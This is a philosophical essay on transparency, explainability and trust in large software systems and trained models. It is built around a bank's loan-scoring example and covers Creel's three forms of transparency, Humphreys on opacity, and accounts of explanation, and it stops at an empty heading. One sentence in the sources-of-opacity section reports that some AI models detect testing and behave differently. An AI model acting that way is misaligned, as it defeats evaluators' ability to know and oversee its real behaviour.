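# Transparency, explainability and trust in large software systems: the philosophical concepts and their use in AI

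## What do transparency, explanation and trust mean when the subject is software?

People act every day on computer results that nobody worked through by hand, such as credit scores, weather forecasts and estimates of a patient's risk of heart disease. Philosophers use three concepts to ask when people are entitled to do this. Transparency is the knowledge a given person has, or can get, of how a system works. An explanation is an answer to a question about why or how something happened. Trust, on most philosophical accounts, is reliance plus something more, such as an expectation of goodwill. Much of the discussion began with scientific computing, especially simulations and climate models, and philosophers later extended it to artificial intelligence.

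The example throughout is a bank's loan system, which has two parts. The first is 200,000 lines of ordinary code that collects applications, fetches credit records and prints letters. Programmers wrote and patched it over many years. The second is a trained scoring model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer adjusted automatically using data about past borrowers. The system refuses an applicant, who wants to know why.

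A real scoring model can have a great many inputs and internal numbers. Wherever arithmetic helps, a toy rule can stand in for it:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments

The bank lends at a score of 1.5 or more. The applicant earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment, so the score is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the bank refuses the loan.

### Algorithm, program and run

The toy rule is an algorithm, an abstract procedure that exists independently of any computer. A program is one way of writing an algorithm down so that a machine can carry it out. Two programmers could write the toy rule in different languages with hardly a line in common. A run is a single execution of the program on a particular machine with particular data.

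Mistakes can enter at any of these points, and an auditor will find them only by looking in the right place. Suppose the rule is sound, but a programmer typed "more than 1.5" where the rule has "1.5 or more". Someone with an income of 50 and one missed payment scores exactly 1.5, so the program refuses a loan that the algorithm would grant. Or suppose the rule and the program are both correct, but the missed payment on our applicant's record belongs to a stranger with the same name. The score should have been 1.6, which is enough for the loan. An auditor who read only the rule and the code would not find this error, because it exists only in the data for that run.

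The philosopher Kathleen Creel bases her account of transparency on this division in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. She distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency) and what happened in a particular run (run transparency), and argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. In one of her scientific examples, researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, and the comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. In another, cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware of telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes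 an approach with finer divisions, a hierarchy of levels from hardware up to elements of the design, but Creel's three kinds of transparency are enough for the case of the refused loan.

### What is different about a trained model

Nobody wrote the scoring model in the sense that programmers wrote the 200,000 lines of code. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that developers of such a model choose its general type, the learning algorithm and the data it learns from, but typically not the final values of its parameters, the model's internal numbers.

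The parameters in the toy rule are 0.04 and 0.5. If a credit officer had picked the 0.5, the bank could ask the officer to defend it. In a trained version, a learning algorithm might start from arbitrary values, compute scores for thousands of past borrowers, compare the scores with who repaid, adjust the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The 0.5 would then be the value reached when training stopped. If someone asked why it was not 0.6, the developers could point to little besides the data and the procedure.

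This makes the phrase "the bank's algorithm" ambiguous. Creel notes that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. The developers may thoroughly understand the learning algorithm but hardly understand the resulting one, which produced the applicant's score.

A learning algorithm could have produced the toy rule, which anyone who can multiply could follow, so training alone does not make a model hard to understand. A model becomes hard to understand when it has many parameters that interact, so that the effect of changing one depends on the values of many others. Someone who knows every parameter may then still lack the knowledge needed to understand the model. Zednik points out that developers usually have access to every value, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation. Many neural networks (models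 built from layers of simple connected units) learn to represent abstract features of their data, and those features do not correspond neatly to individual parameters.

### Three questions that come apart

The refusal raises three questions. Can I see how the system works? Can someone tell me why it did this? Should I depend on it? The first is about transparency, the second about explanation, and the third about whether trust, or at least reliance, would be well placed. Whether software can be trusted in the full sense is a separate dispute. The bank can easily have transparency, explanation or well-placed trust without the other two.

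Suppose the bank publishes all 200,000 lines and every parameter of the model, and nobody can make sense of them. This is disclosure, the release of information, but whether it is also transparency depends on the definition. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, define transparency as the level to which a system provides information about its internal workings and its training data, and the bank has done well by that standard. Creel defines transparency as knowledge, which the bank has not yet provided. Her definition is more helpful here because the applicant knows no more after publication than before.

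An engineer with the parameters and the applicant's data could trace the calculation through a small neural network unit by unit and arrive at the same score. This is a kind of transparency, because the engineer would know how the program runs. But Creel observes that the trace would not show why the network classifies successfully or how much each unit contributed to the result. The engineer still could not explain the score to the applicant, and would have no reason to think it was a good one.

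An explanation can also be given on its own. Suppose the bank's letter gives the reason for refusal as "too short a time at your present address". Banks care about this kind of thing, so the applicant may well accept it, but the toy rule contains no term for address. Someone with the same income and the same missed payment who had lived in the same house for thirty years would also score 1.1. The stated reason is false, and an applicant who stays put because of it will be refused again if nothing else changes.

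Something similar can happen without anyone lying. LIME, a well-known method for explaining a model's outputs after the fact, fits a much simpler formula to the model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained, then reports the few factors that weigh most in that formula. In a medical example that Creel discusses, a doctor sees a diagnosis of flu with a short list of symptoms, but the diagnostic network weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors. Creel still considers LIME an advance because the simple formula matches the network's behaviour for patients similar to this one. But a doctor would be mistaken to take the list as a record of how the network reached its diagnosis.

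The opposite failure is an answer that is true but explains nothing. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider a bank that tells a refused applicant that the algorithm's output was "no". They grant that this may be a reason for the refusal but deny that it explains the refusal, just as "because I said so" doesn't explain to a child why there will be no second piece of candy.

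Systems that are dependable but neither transparent nor explained are probably the most common case. The bank's model might forecast default rates accurately for ten years without anyone at the bank being able to say how. Creel describes real examples in medicine, where neural networks predict disease successfully but their developers often can't give reasons for the outputs. She also notes that doctors decline to use diagnostic aids that demonstrably reduce errors, partly because the aids come without explanations. So people may refuse to rely on a dependable system, just as they may trust the false letter when they shouldn't.

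A good forecasting record is also more useful to the bank than to the applicant. The bank needs little more than accurate default rates because it cares about thousands of loans together, while the applicant cares about one. The bank also observes repayment only from people it lends to, so ten years of accurate forecasts about borrowers provide little direct evidence of how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

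Writers on AI do not distinguish these words consistently. Besold and Uckelman quote the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who complained in 2016 that researchers used a related term, "interpretability", as if it were a mathematical term, even though it had no agreed meaning. When a writer calls a system "transparent" or "explainable", it helps to check which of the three questions the writer has answered.

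### Transparent to whom?

Whether someone can see how a software system works depends on who they are. Tomsett and colleagues sort the people around a machine learning system into six roles, and use a loan application as one of their worked examples. The roles are the system's creators, the operators who enter data and receive outputs, the executors who make decisions based on those outputs, the decision-subjects whom the decisions affect, the data-subjects whose records trained the model, and the examiners who audit it. One person can fill several roles.

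Zednik adopts this scheme and asks what each person at the bank needs to know. The teller needs to know to enter dates of birth with the year first. The back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk (the imaginary system outputs a risk, so high numbers are bad). The applicant needs to know which factors counted. A regulator needs to find out whether the model has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. If it has, the engineer who must remove the association needs to know which internal variables encode it.

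The same system can be transparent to the teller, who knows everything the job requires, and opaque to the engineer who built it, who has more expertise but a harder question to answer. Zednik takes the idea that opacity is relative to a person from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines it in terms of what a particular person does not know at a particular time. Zednik's account also implies that several of these people would gain little from looking inside the machine. The applicant and the regulator mostly want to know which facts about people the model has learned, and those are facts about the world outside it.

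Scientists have their own version of this problem. An economist who used the bank's scores to study household debt would need to know whether a pattern in them came from the households or from the software. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider face the same problem on a much larger scale. According to Creel, their software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second and discards the rest. Some physicists called it "a nightmare" when colleagues proposed sorting the collisions with neural networks whose choices nobody could reconstruct.

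One person may want to hide what another wants to see. Tomsett and colleagues mention a lender's worry that applicants will game a system they understand too well. Under the toy rule, an applicant who knows the formula knows that reporting an income of 50 instead of 40 raises the score from 1.1 to exactly 1.5. Conflicts can also arise without any cheating. Regulators and auditors may demand rigorous documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that such formality can clash with the simplicity that end users want. In practice, engineers' needs have tended to come first. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that explanations of single outputs were used mostly by engineers and data scientists, to check models before release, and seldom by the people whom the outputs affected.

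### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* explains why the applicant can't see how the system works, and most later writers start from its explanation. In Besold and Uckelman's summary, this opacity can have any of three causes.

The first is secrecy. The bank may keep its scoring rule secret to protect it from competitors or to conceal something. A real case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that anyone with statistical training could assess COMPAS if given access, and that only trade-secret protection prevents this. When a defendant challenged the tool, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify its method but still allowed its use, with written warnings and a ban on letting the score determine a sentence.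 Legislators and judges can remedy this kind of opacity by forcing disclosure.

The second obstacle is lack of skill. If the bank published the toy rule as a page of code, many applicants could not read it, because reading code takes specialist training. Publication would not help them much unless they took a programming course or had help from a friend who had taken one.

The third root is scale and complexity. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises mathematically over a very large number of dimensions at once, and the way people reason and attach meanings to things. Even when the bank has published everything, an expert reader still cannot follow how the inputs led to the score. Ordinary code can also be too complex for an expert to follow. Creel gives the example of climate models, to which programmers have added so many local fixes, with no theoretical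 motive beyond making the model run, that the model may no longer carry out the algorithm it appears to. The same could well be true of two hundred thousand lines of old banking code.

Later authors have revised the list. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) also distinguishes three types of opacity: "shallow" opacity is a matter of power structures, "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity concerns informational content and how well it holds up against new methods or additional data. Rost lists six types. One that Burrell's scheme did not cover arises because some recent AI models detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, so even an evaluator with full access may not know what the model will do in use.

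Most of what follows concerns the third source, because it remains when the other two are removed. How hard it is to remove is disputed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because nobody has the time or capacity to work through them, from systems that are opaque in principle, and it puts virtually all models trained on large datasets in both groups. The claim about practice is hard to dispute, because a competent person cannot inspect every connection in a large model, and developers who retrain it every few weeks may replace it before any review is complete. The claim about principle rests partly on the fact that training sets part of the program without human oversight. This is weaker support, because people come to understand many things that nobody designed, and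 the toy rule would be just as easy to follow if a machine had found it.

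## What stops people from seeing how a large system works?

Most philosophical work on this question starts from definitions by Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he described a process as transparent if a person can break it down into steps between input and output, where each step is acceptable by the standards of the field, both alone and in combination with the others. In a 2009 article he turned to what the person knows, and gave two definitions of opacity. In ordinary words, they are:

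- A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if, at that time, the person does not know all of the elements of it that matter for judging its result.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that only processes can be opaque in this sense, so a computation may be opaque even though the formula or algorithm it uses is not. The word "all" makes the first definition strict. If an engineer knows everything about the bank's system except how one patch rounds incomes, and the rounding can change a score, the process is still opaque to that engineer. But the definition refers to a particular time, so the process stops being opaque to the engineer once they read the patch.

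The definition leaves open which elements matter. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, treat the process as an argument for its result, so the elements that matter are the steps of the argument. A person may be unable to follow the argument because the steps are unavailable, for example when the machine discards them as fast as it produces them, or because the person has every step but cannot check them all. How much there is to check depends on what the person already knows. Durán and Formanek's example is a machine-code program that prints "hello world". Someone who knows how the processor's circuits add two binary digits does not need to check each addition, and so can justify every step of the run.

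Greif adds in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that which details matter depends on people's interests, and that there is often no common standard for deciding between them. The order in which the bank's code fetches two credit records doesn't matter to the applicant, but it matters a lot to an engineer looking for a fault that appears in only one order.

In the definition of essential opacity, the hardest phrase to interpret is "impossible, given the nature of" the person. Durán and Formanek consider several readings. If "impossible" means logically impossible, nothing is essentially opaque, because someone could follow a trillion steps without contradiction. A metaphysical reading needs an account of human essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and a physical reading needs a choice of physical theory. They settle on a common-sense reading, in which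 people have finite time, space and mental capacities, and a process is essentially opaque if nobody with those limits could justify its steps.

Humphreys attributed much of the difficulty of following a computation to its speed. Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow as it happens, yet anyone who can read the code and the logs can understand it a moment later. The obstacle is the computation's length and complexity. Suppose a small neural network needs a million multiplications for one score. A person doing one every ten seconds without sleeping would need 116 days. A court might wait that long, but a credit officer with twenty minutes can't. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, includes this time limit in the definition by calling a process opaque if the person responsible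 for a decision cannot survey its steps in time.

### More and less opaque

San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees and that Humphreys's definitions allow this, although philosophers usually discuss opacity as something a process either has or lacks. A person's knowledge of a process can change over time, two people can know different amounts about the same process, and one person can find some processes harder to follow than others. San Pedro argues that essential opacity also comes in degrees, but that human capacities limit how far a person can reduce it.

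San Pedro's example is a swinging pendulum. Its angle θ obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. Standard methods don't solve this equation, so a computer has to work out the motion numerically. For small swings, though, sin θ is very close to θ. A physicist who knows this can replace one with the other, and the simpler equation has an exact solution:

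θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

A student can derive this on paper. Expert knowledge has made an opaque process transparent, and San Pedro concludes, contrary to Humphreys, that computer simulations need not be opaque to people.

San Pedro answers the objection that the second calculation is no longer a computer simulation by saying that simulating, in a broad sense, includes choosing and simplifying the model as well as doing the calculations. San Pedro also raises a more worrying possibility, that the expert's knowledge is itself opaque, in which case the opacity has only moved from the calculation to the expert. The transparent calculation also answers only part of the original question, because θ exceeds sin θ by about half a percent at a swing of 10 degrees but by about 21 percent at 60 degrees. The bank could similarly use the toy rule for applicants with steady salaries and short credit histories,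 so that any officer could check those scores by hand. But somebody would have to decide which applicants the toy rule suits, and might find that decision hard to explain.

### The system or the person

Greif notes that some writers use "opacity" for a property of an AI system, while others use it for a person's situation with respect to the system. Humphreys defines it in the second way. On Greif's reading, even essential opacity is essential only to the extent that people have no realistic way to get past their limits, and it is not firmly grounded in the process.

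Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees with accounts that attribute opacity to people's limitations. Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations and does not change when they do. A simple case might be a bank system that overwrites each credit record when the next one arrives. If nobody keeps a copy, nobody can later find out which data led to a refusal, not even an auditor with a perfect memory and unlimited time.

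Humphreys's first definition still covers this case, because the auditor fails to know something that matters, but it doesn't identify the cause, which is how the bank stores data. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) similarly objects that a definition based only on the person overlooks cases where overcoming the person's limits is not the best remedy. Here the bank should keep its records, and training auditors would not substitute for that. So opacity can always be opacity to somebody, as Humphreys held, even when its cause lies in the system rather than the person.

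### How ordinary code becomes opaque

A general circulation model, which simulates the movement of the atmosphere and oceans, has several million lines of code, according to Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*. Programmers normally divide this much code into modules so that they can understand one piece at a time. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this strategy fails for climate models.

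Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that scientists lack analytic understanding of climate models, by which they mean the ability to say how much each part contributes to a model's successes and failures. They give three reasons. First, modules for clouds, ice, oceans and so on interact continually during a run, so the output is not a sum of separate results. If a new cloud module changes the forecast, the change may be due to how it interacts with the chemistry or the vegetation. Lenhard and Winsberg call this fuzzy modularity. Second, programmers add kludges, the theoretically unmotivated local fixes that Creel mentions, to improve the whole model's performance at that moment. Third, later parts of the model come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the old parts hard to change. They call this "generative entrenchment", a term borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

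The same thing can easily happen in old business software. Suppose one branch of the bank used to record monthly pay, so a programmer multiplied its income figures by 12. When the branch switched to annual pay, another programmer was afraid to change the old line and instead divided by 12 later in the code. The scores are correct, but a third programmer then writes a report that reads the income figure between those two steps, and the branch's customers appear to earn twelve times what they do. A description of the bank's lending rule would not mention the two calculations or the error they cause in the report.

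Lenhard and Winsberg cite projects that compared climate models from different institutions. The organisers had hoped to trace disagreements to particular parts of the models, but largely postponed or dropped that aim. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) replies with a case in which scientists did find the source of an error. A model at the American National Center for Atmospheric Research gave surface temperatures that were too high when it used new emissions data. The scientists ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the parts that produce clouds, which depend on particles in the air.

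Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that nobody worked out exactly how much of the error was due to the clouds. O'Loughlin observes that this answer would dismiss every possible diagnosis and make it pointless to look at evidence at all. O'Loughlin also suspects that the comparison projects had trouble because they involved dozens of models and knowledge scattered among many experts, more than because any one model was impenetrable. O'Loughlin's argument seems enough to refute Lenhard and Winsberg's claim that diagnosis is impossible. It does little against their weaker claim that analytic understanding is extremely difficult, since diagnosing this one error took three hundred runs.

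Someone who finds the faulty part of a system may still not understand how the system works. Creel's example is a 1978 model by the economist Ray Fair, in which a strong economy gets the party in power re-elected. The model's success comes from one known factor, but political scientists still wanted to know how that factor produces the result.

### Is it just bad engineering?

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that Lenhard and Winsberg describe badly built software and mistake its faults for unavoidable ones. Newman treats a kludge as a defect that has not shown itself yet. Programmers who take such shortcuts to get a system working incur "technical debt", which leaves their successors with errors and maintenance work. If engineers separate the modules cleanly, they can find and correct mistakes without checking every possible path through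 the code. Newman concludes that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque".

The evidence comes from a study of defects in a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years, which Newman describes in a companion paper, *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015). Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. About 80 percent of these multi-component defects were in 20 percent of the components. This is good evidence that architecture matters and that engineers can find out where defects are concentrated. It is weaker evidence that good architecture would remove opacity, since professional engineers kept working with the same defect-prone components release after release.

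Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering produces opacity of its own. Engineers deliberately practise information hiding, which means writing a module so that other programmers can see what it does but not how it does it. The hidden details are essential inside the module but unnecessary for designing the rest of the system. Nobody could build large programs without information hiding, but it means that a programmer often can't relate a program to what the machine physically does.

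An engineer can always open a module to see its hidden details, as Newman could point out, but must first suspect that something is wrong there. Suppose one module of the bank's system reports the number of missed payments and counts a payment as missed after one day, while the programmer of the next module assumes thirty days. Both modules are tidy and work as their programmers intended, but applicants who paid a week late get the wrong score. Creel describes a real hazard of this kind in the programming language Python. Its ready-made functions for integration accept many types of data and may return a number without doing the calculation the programmer expected. Programmers can't easily find the error by tracing their own code.

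Scientists may also be unable to follow Newman's advice fully. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) argues that adjusting parameters and adding kludges are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations, and that both erode modularity. If so, good practice can slow the erosion but not prevent it. The bank has an easier task than the climate scientists, because missed payments and addresses don't interact continually as clouds and oceans do. Newman's objection is therefore most convincing for the 200,000 lines of code. It is much less relevant to the scoring model, because the developers did not divide the learned rule into modules with stated functions.

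### Three forms of transparency

Creel thinks philosophers gave up on transparency too early because they expected too much from one kind of transparency. Humphreys hoped that anyone who could break a process into acceptable steps would also discover the algorithm. Creel replies that the steps of a program are always available in principle, but we often learn very little from them. She distinguishes functional transparency (of the algorithm), structural transparency (of the code) and run transparency (of a particular execution), and each can occur without the others.

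An engineer who traces a score through a neural network, unit by unit, learns the steps of the calculation but not the rule the network follows. Even with a complete trace, the engineer would not know why a second network classifies differently.

The Dark Energy Survey had the reverse problem. Its scientists knew which model their two packages, CLASS (written in C) and CAMB (written in Fortran), had to compute. They had functional transparency, but not enough structural transparency to notice the coding errors that comparing the packages exposed. Some of the remaining disagreement came from details such as the accuracy of numerical integration.

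Cosmic rays can flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and knowing when this has happened is a matter of run transparency. Engineers use special circuits to resist such flips, and they detect and repair the ones that occur. Run transparency can also exist without the other kinds of transparency. A bank clerk who sees in the log that a stranger's missed payment went into the applicant's score knows what went wrong in that run, even if the clerk can't read code and has never seen the scoring rule.

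Creel drew on David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries them out. Functional transparency is close to Marr's middle level, and run transparency is close to the hardware level. Creel's scheme has no counterpart to Marr's top level, which is a gap for some purposes. An auditor could know the bank's rule, its code and how the program ran without asking whether the bank should compute the chance of default rather than, for example, how large a loan the applicant could repay.

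The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed two other tests in 2016. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and go through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The toy rule passes both tests. A rule that multiplied income by age, then divided the result by the number of missed payments plus seven, would be simulatable because anyone can do the arithmetic, but it would not be decomposable because nobody could say what the result stood for. A rule that added up 50,000 small adjustments, one for each kind of purchase, might be decomposable but would take too long to work through.

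Creel approves of Lipton's time limit but objects that following one path from input to output shows little about the whole system. If the bank's program prints an error message whenever the date of birth is missing, that path is very easy to follow, but it would be odd to call the program transparent for that reason. She thinks structural transparency, which requires knowing how the parts relate, captures what is best in both of Lipton's tests.

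The three forms apply differently to the two parts of the loan system:

| Form | The 200,000 lines of ordinary code | The trained scoring model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional: which rule does it follow? | Partly known. Patches may have changed the rule that the manual describes. | Mostly unknown. Nobody wrote the rule down. |
| Structural: how does the code carry the rule out? | Obtainable with effort, if engineers map the modules and their connections. | Engineers can trace every step, but the trace does not show what each step contributes. |
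| Run: what happened to this applicant? | Known, if the bank keeps logs and copies of the records it used. | The applicant's data are easy to find. The influence of past borrowers' data is not. |

### Learning, representations and updates

The last cell of the table points to a difficulty with using this scheme for AI. A trained model has two histories, the calculation that produced the applicant's score and the training that produced the model. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that philosophers have concentrated on opaque predictions and neglected opaque learning. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how a network's parameters develop during training and of the phenomena that appear in the process. One such phenomenon is "grokking", in which a network that has only memorised its training examples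 suddenly begins, much later, to handle new ones correctly. Grokking surprised researchers even though they had access to everything in the training process.

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the parameters' starting values can grow into large ones, just as a ball placed on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side. Training also involves feedback, since each adjustment to the parameters depends on earlier ones. The outcome is also sensitive to the training data. They add that developers could not remove these properties without changing how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

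A rule as simple as the toy one has a single best setting for its data, and training will approach it from almost any starting point. With a neural network, the result can depend on where training starts. The bank might train two networks on the same records from different starting values and find them equally accurate, yet only one would have given our applicant the loan. The bank can record the starting values and repeat the training exactly, but that would not explain why one network was stricter than the other.

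It is unclear where opacity about training belongs among Creel's three forms of transparency. Søgaard, in *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, places it under the functional form, which works if functional transparency includes knowing why a rule turned out as it did. But Creel defines functional transparency as knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and developers do know the learning algorithm. If they also have the code and a complete log of the training run, they have all three forms of transparency for the training and still do not understand it, because the three forms are kinds of knowledge and Stein and Raidl ask for understanding. Creel invites others to subdivide her forms, so this is perhaps a gap in the scheme more than an error.

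People may also be unable to tell what a model has learned to represent. Humphreys later called this "representational opacity", and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains it with examples. A psychiatrist who helps to build a model might choose cortical thickness as a variable, and colleagues can discuss whether that was wise. A neural network can instead construct its own variables from the raw image. These are often distributed across many units and implicit, so people must do further work to find out what they refer to. As a result, a network may detect cancer by relying on non-medical information that happens to be in the image, and researchers will have trouble anticipating this.

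Greif, following the philosopher Florian Boge, separates ignorance of how a model operates from ignorance of what it represents, and gives a reason why removing the first may not remove the second. A single brushstroke in a painting can represent something, such as a branch, but a letter of the alphabet represents nothing until it is part of a word. The basic operations of a computer are like letters, because the same few operations are used to model anything at all. Someone could know every operation in the bank's model and still not know that a certain combination of them represents "has recently lost a job". Creel's functional transparency concerns the algorithm and does not obviously include knowledge of what the operations represent. Marr's middle level does include it, at least in name, since it covers both representation and algorithm.

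Researchers can sometimes reduce this kind of opacity. Creel describes how Google engineers used a network that recognised objects in photographs to generate images it would classify as dumbbells. The images showed forearms and biceps as well as dumbbells, and the engineers guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because the images revealed something about the training data, though they also revealed what the network had learned to represent. Ratti, too, thinks Humphreys was overly pessimistic, since scientists keep control over other important parts of a machine learning project even when they don't control the learned representations.

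Updates create opacity for people who already know a system well. In Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, the central case is an expert user who cannot say why the current version of a model gives one output when the previous version gave another for the same input. Suppose the bank retrains the toy rule, and the new version is

score = 0.045 × income in thousands − 0.3 × missed payments

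Our applicant, whose income and record have not changed, now scores 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 and gets the loan. The rule is simple enough for the officer to explain the 0.4 increase. The greater weight on income added 0.2, and the smaller penalty for a missed payment added the other 0.2. In a network whose parameters interact, it may not be possible to divide a change in the output so neatly among the changes in the parameters.

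Ferrario and Hatherley are especially concerned that a change to the model can make what experienced users have learned misleading. For example, a credit officer may have noticed over the years that the old model was too harsh on self-employed people, and started rechecking their refusals. If the new model is too lenient with them, the officer is still rechecking refusals when the errors are now in the approvals. The bank may have kept no usable record of the change, buried it in technical documents, or described it in terms the officer can't use. Announcing every change would not help much, because the officer would soon stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, but this requires someone to judge in advance which changes will matter to which users.

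All of this can also happen without trained models. A patch to the ordinary code that changed the cut-off from 1.5 to 1.4 would have a similar effect on an officer who had not heard about it. Humphreys's first definition covers such cases well because it refers to what a person knows about a process at a particular time. San Pedro used this reference to time to show that opacity can shrink as people learn. Regular updates can also make it grow, even for someone who has forgotten nothing.

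## Which philosophical accounts of explanation fit a program or a trained model?

Someone who knows how a system works still has to turn that knowledge into an answer when asked why something happened. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes such an answer an explanation, and we can test their accounts on two events at the bank. In the first, the bank refused our applicant, who scored 1.1 when the cut-off was 1.5. The second is a crash in the ordinary code. One module calculates each applicant's average monthly repayment by dividing total repayments by the number of months in the credit record. One night it processes an applicant who opened their first account that day, so the record is zero months long. The program tries to divide by zero and stops.

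### Derivation from laws

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim began the modern debate in 1948 with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the model treats an explanation as a valid argument whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. The premises must be true, and at least one must be a law of nature without which the argument would be invalid. Such an argument shows that the event was to be expected. For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their earlier positions and velocities.

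Both events at the bank have explanations like this if the bank's rules count as laws. The scoring rule, the cut-off, an income of 40 thousand and one missed payment together entail a refusal. The processor's rules, the code and that night's data together entail a crash. A full execution trace, which lists every instruction the machine carried out, would show each step of that derivation. Whether the scoring rule is a law is debatable. Hempel contrasted a law, that gases expand when heated under constant pressure, with an accidental truth, that all members of a certain school board are bald. The scoring rule falls between the two, because it determines what score a person who never applied would have got, but the bank could change it at any time.

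Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept "law-like" premises and apply the model to an 18-layer neural network, trained on 41,479 images, that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain one classification, they would list every connection and weight in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. Nobody could take in this list, but they still count it as an explanation, because a valid deduction stays valid however many premises it has. In their view, complexity can make an explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. This position is consistent, but it sets a very low standard, since the bank could meet it by sending the applicant a trace.

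The model also has trouble with the direction of explanation. The height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light entail the length of the shadow, and they seem to explain it. But the length of the shadow, the angle and the same laws also entail the flagpole's height, and nobody thinks the shadow explains that height. The toy rule can be reversed in the same way. A score of 1.1 and one missed payment entail an income of (1.1 + 0.5) / 0.04 = 40 thousand, but the score doesn't explain why the applicant earns that much.

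Irrelevant premises are another problem. In an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones takes them, and so John Jones fails to get pregnant. Likewise, the bank refuses every left-handed applicant who scores below 1.5. A letter that gave this as the reason would satisfy Hempel's conditions, at least if the generalisation is law-like, but it would badly mislead a left-handed applicant.

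### What would have made a difference

James Woodward's interventionist account deals with both problems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention changes the first thing in a way that can affect the second only through that change. An explanation needs a true causal generalisation and the actual starting values. Together these must entail the outcome and show how it would have differed if those values had been different.

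An income of 50 thousand, or a record with no missed payment, would have got the applicant the loan. Being right-handed would have changed nothing, so handedness isn't part of the explanation. The account also gets the direction of explanation right, because if a clerk overwrote the score with 1.6, the applicant's income would still be 40 thousand. To test what caused the crash, an engineer can put in a record one month long and watch the program finish, then restore the empty record, change the applicant's name and watch it crash again. Unlike an astronomer, who can't move Mars, an engineer can actually make the changes, so this account suits software unusually well.

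Woodward calls a generalisation invariant over the range of interventions for which it continues to hold. Hooke's law, that a spring's pull is proportional to its extension, holds until someone stretches the spring too far. The law of gravity holds over a far wider range. The toy rule holds for any income a clerk types in, though only until the bank retrains the model. A simple statement about a complicated model may hold over a much narrower range. Suppose "each extra thousand of income adds 0.04" is correct for our applicant up to 45 thousand and wrong after that. If the applicant relied on it, they would expect a loan at 50 thousand and might not get one.

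A familiar objection to Woodward's account is that it is circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. This matters to philosophers who, like Hempel, want to define causation in other terms, but it hardly matters to an engineer with a crashed program. For software, a worse problem is that too many things qualify as causes, and Woodward's conditions do not pick out the one worth mentioning. The program would not have crashed if someone had cut the power an hour earlier, and the bank would not have refused the applicant if she had not applied.

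### Parts and what they do

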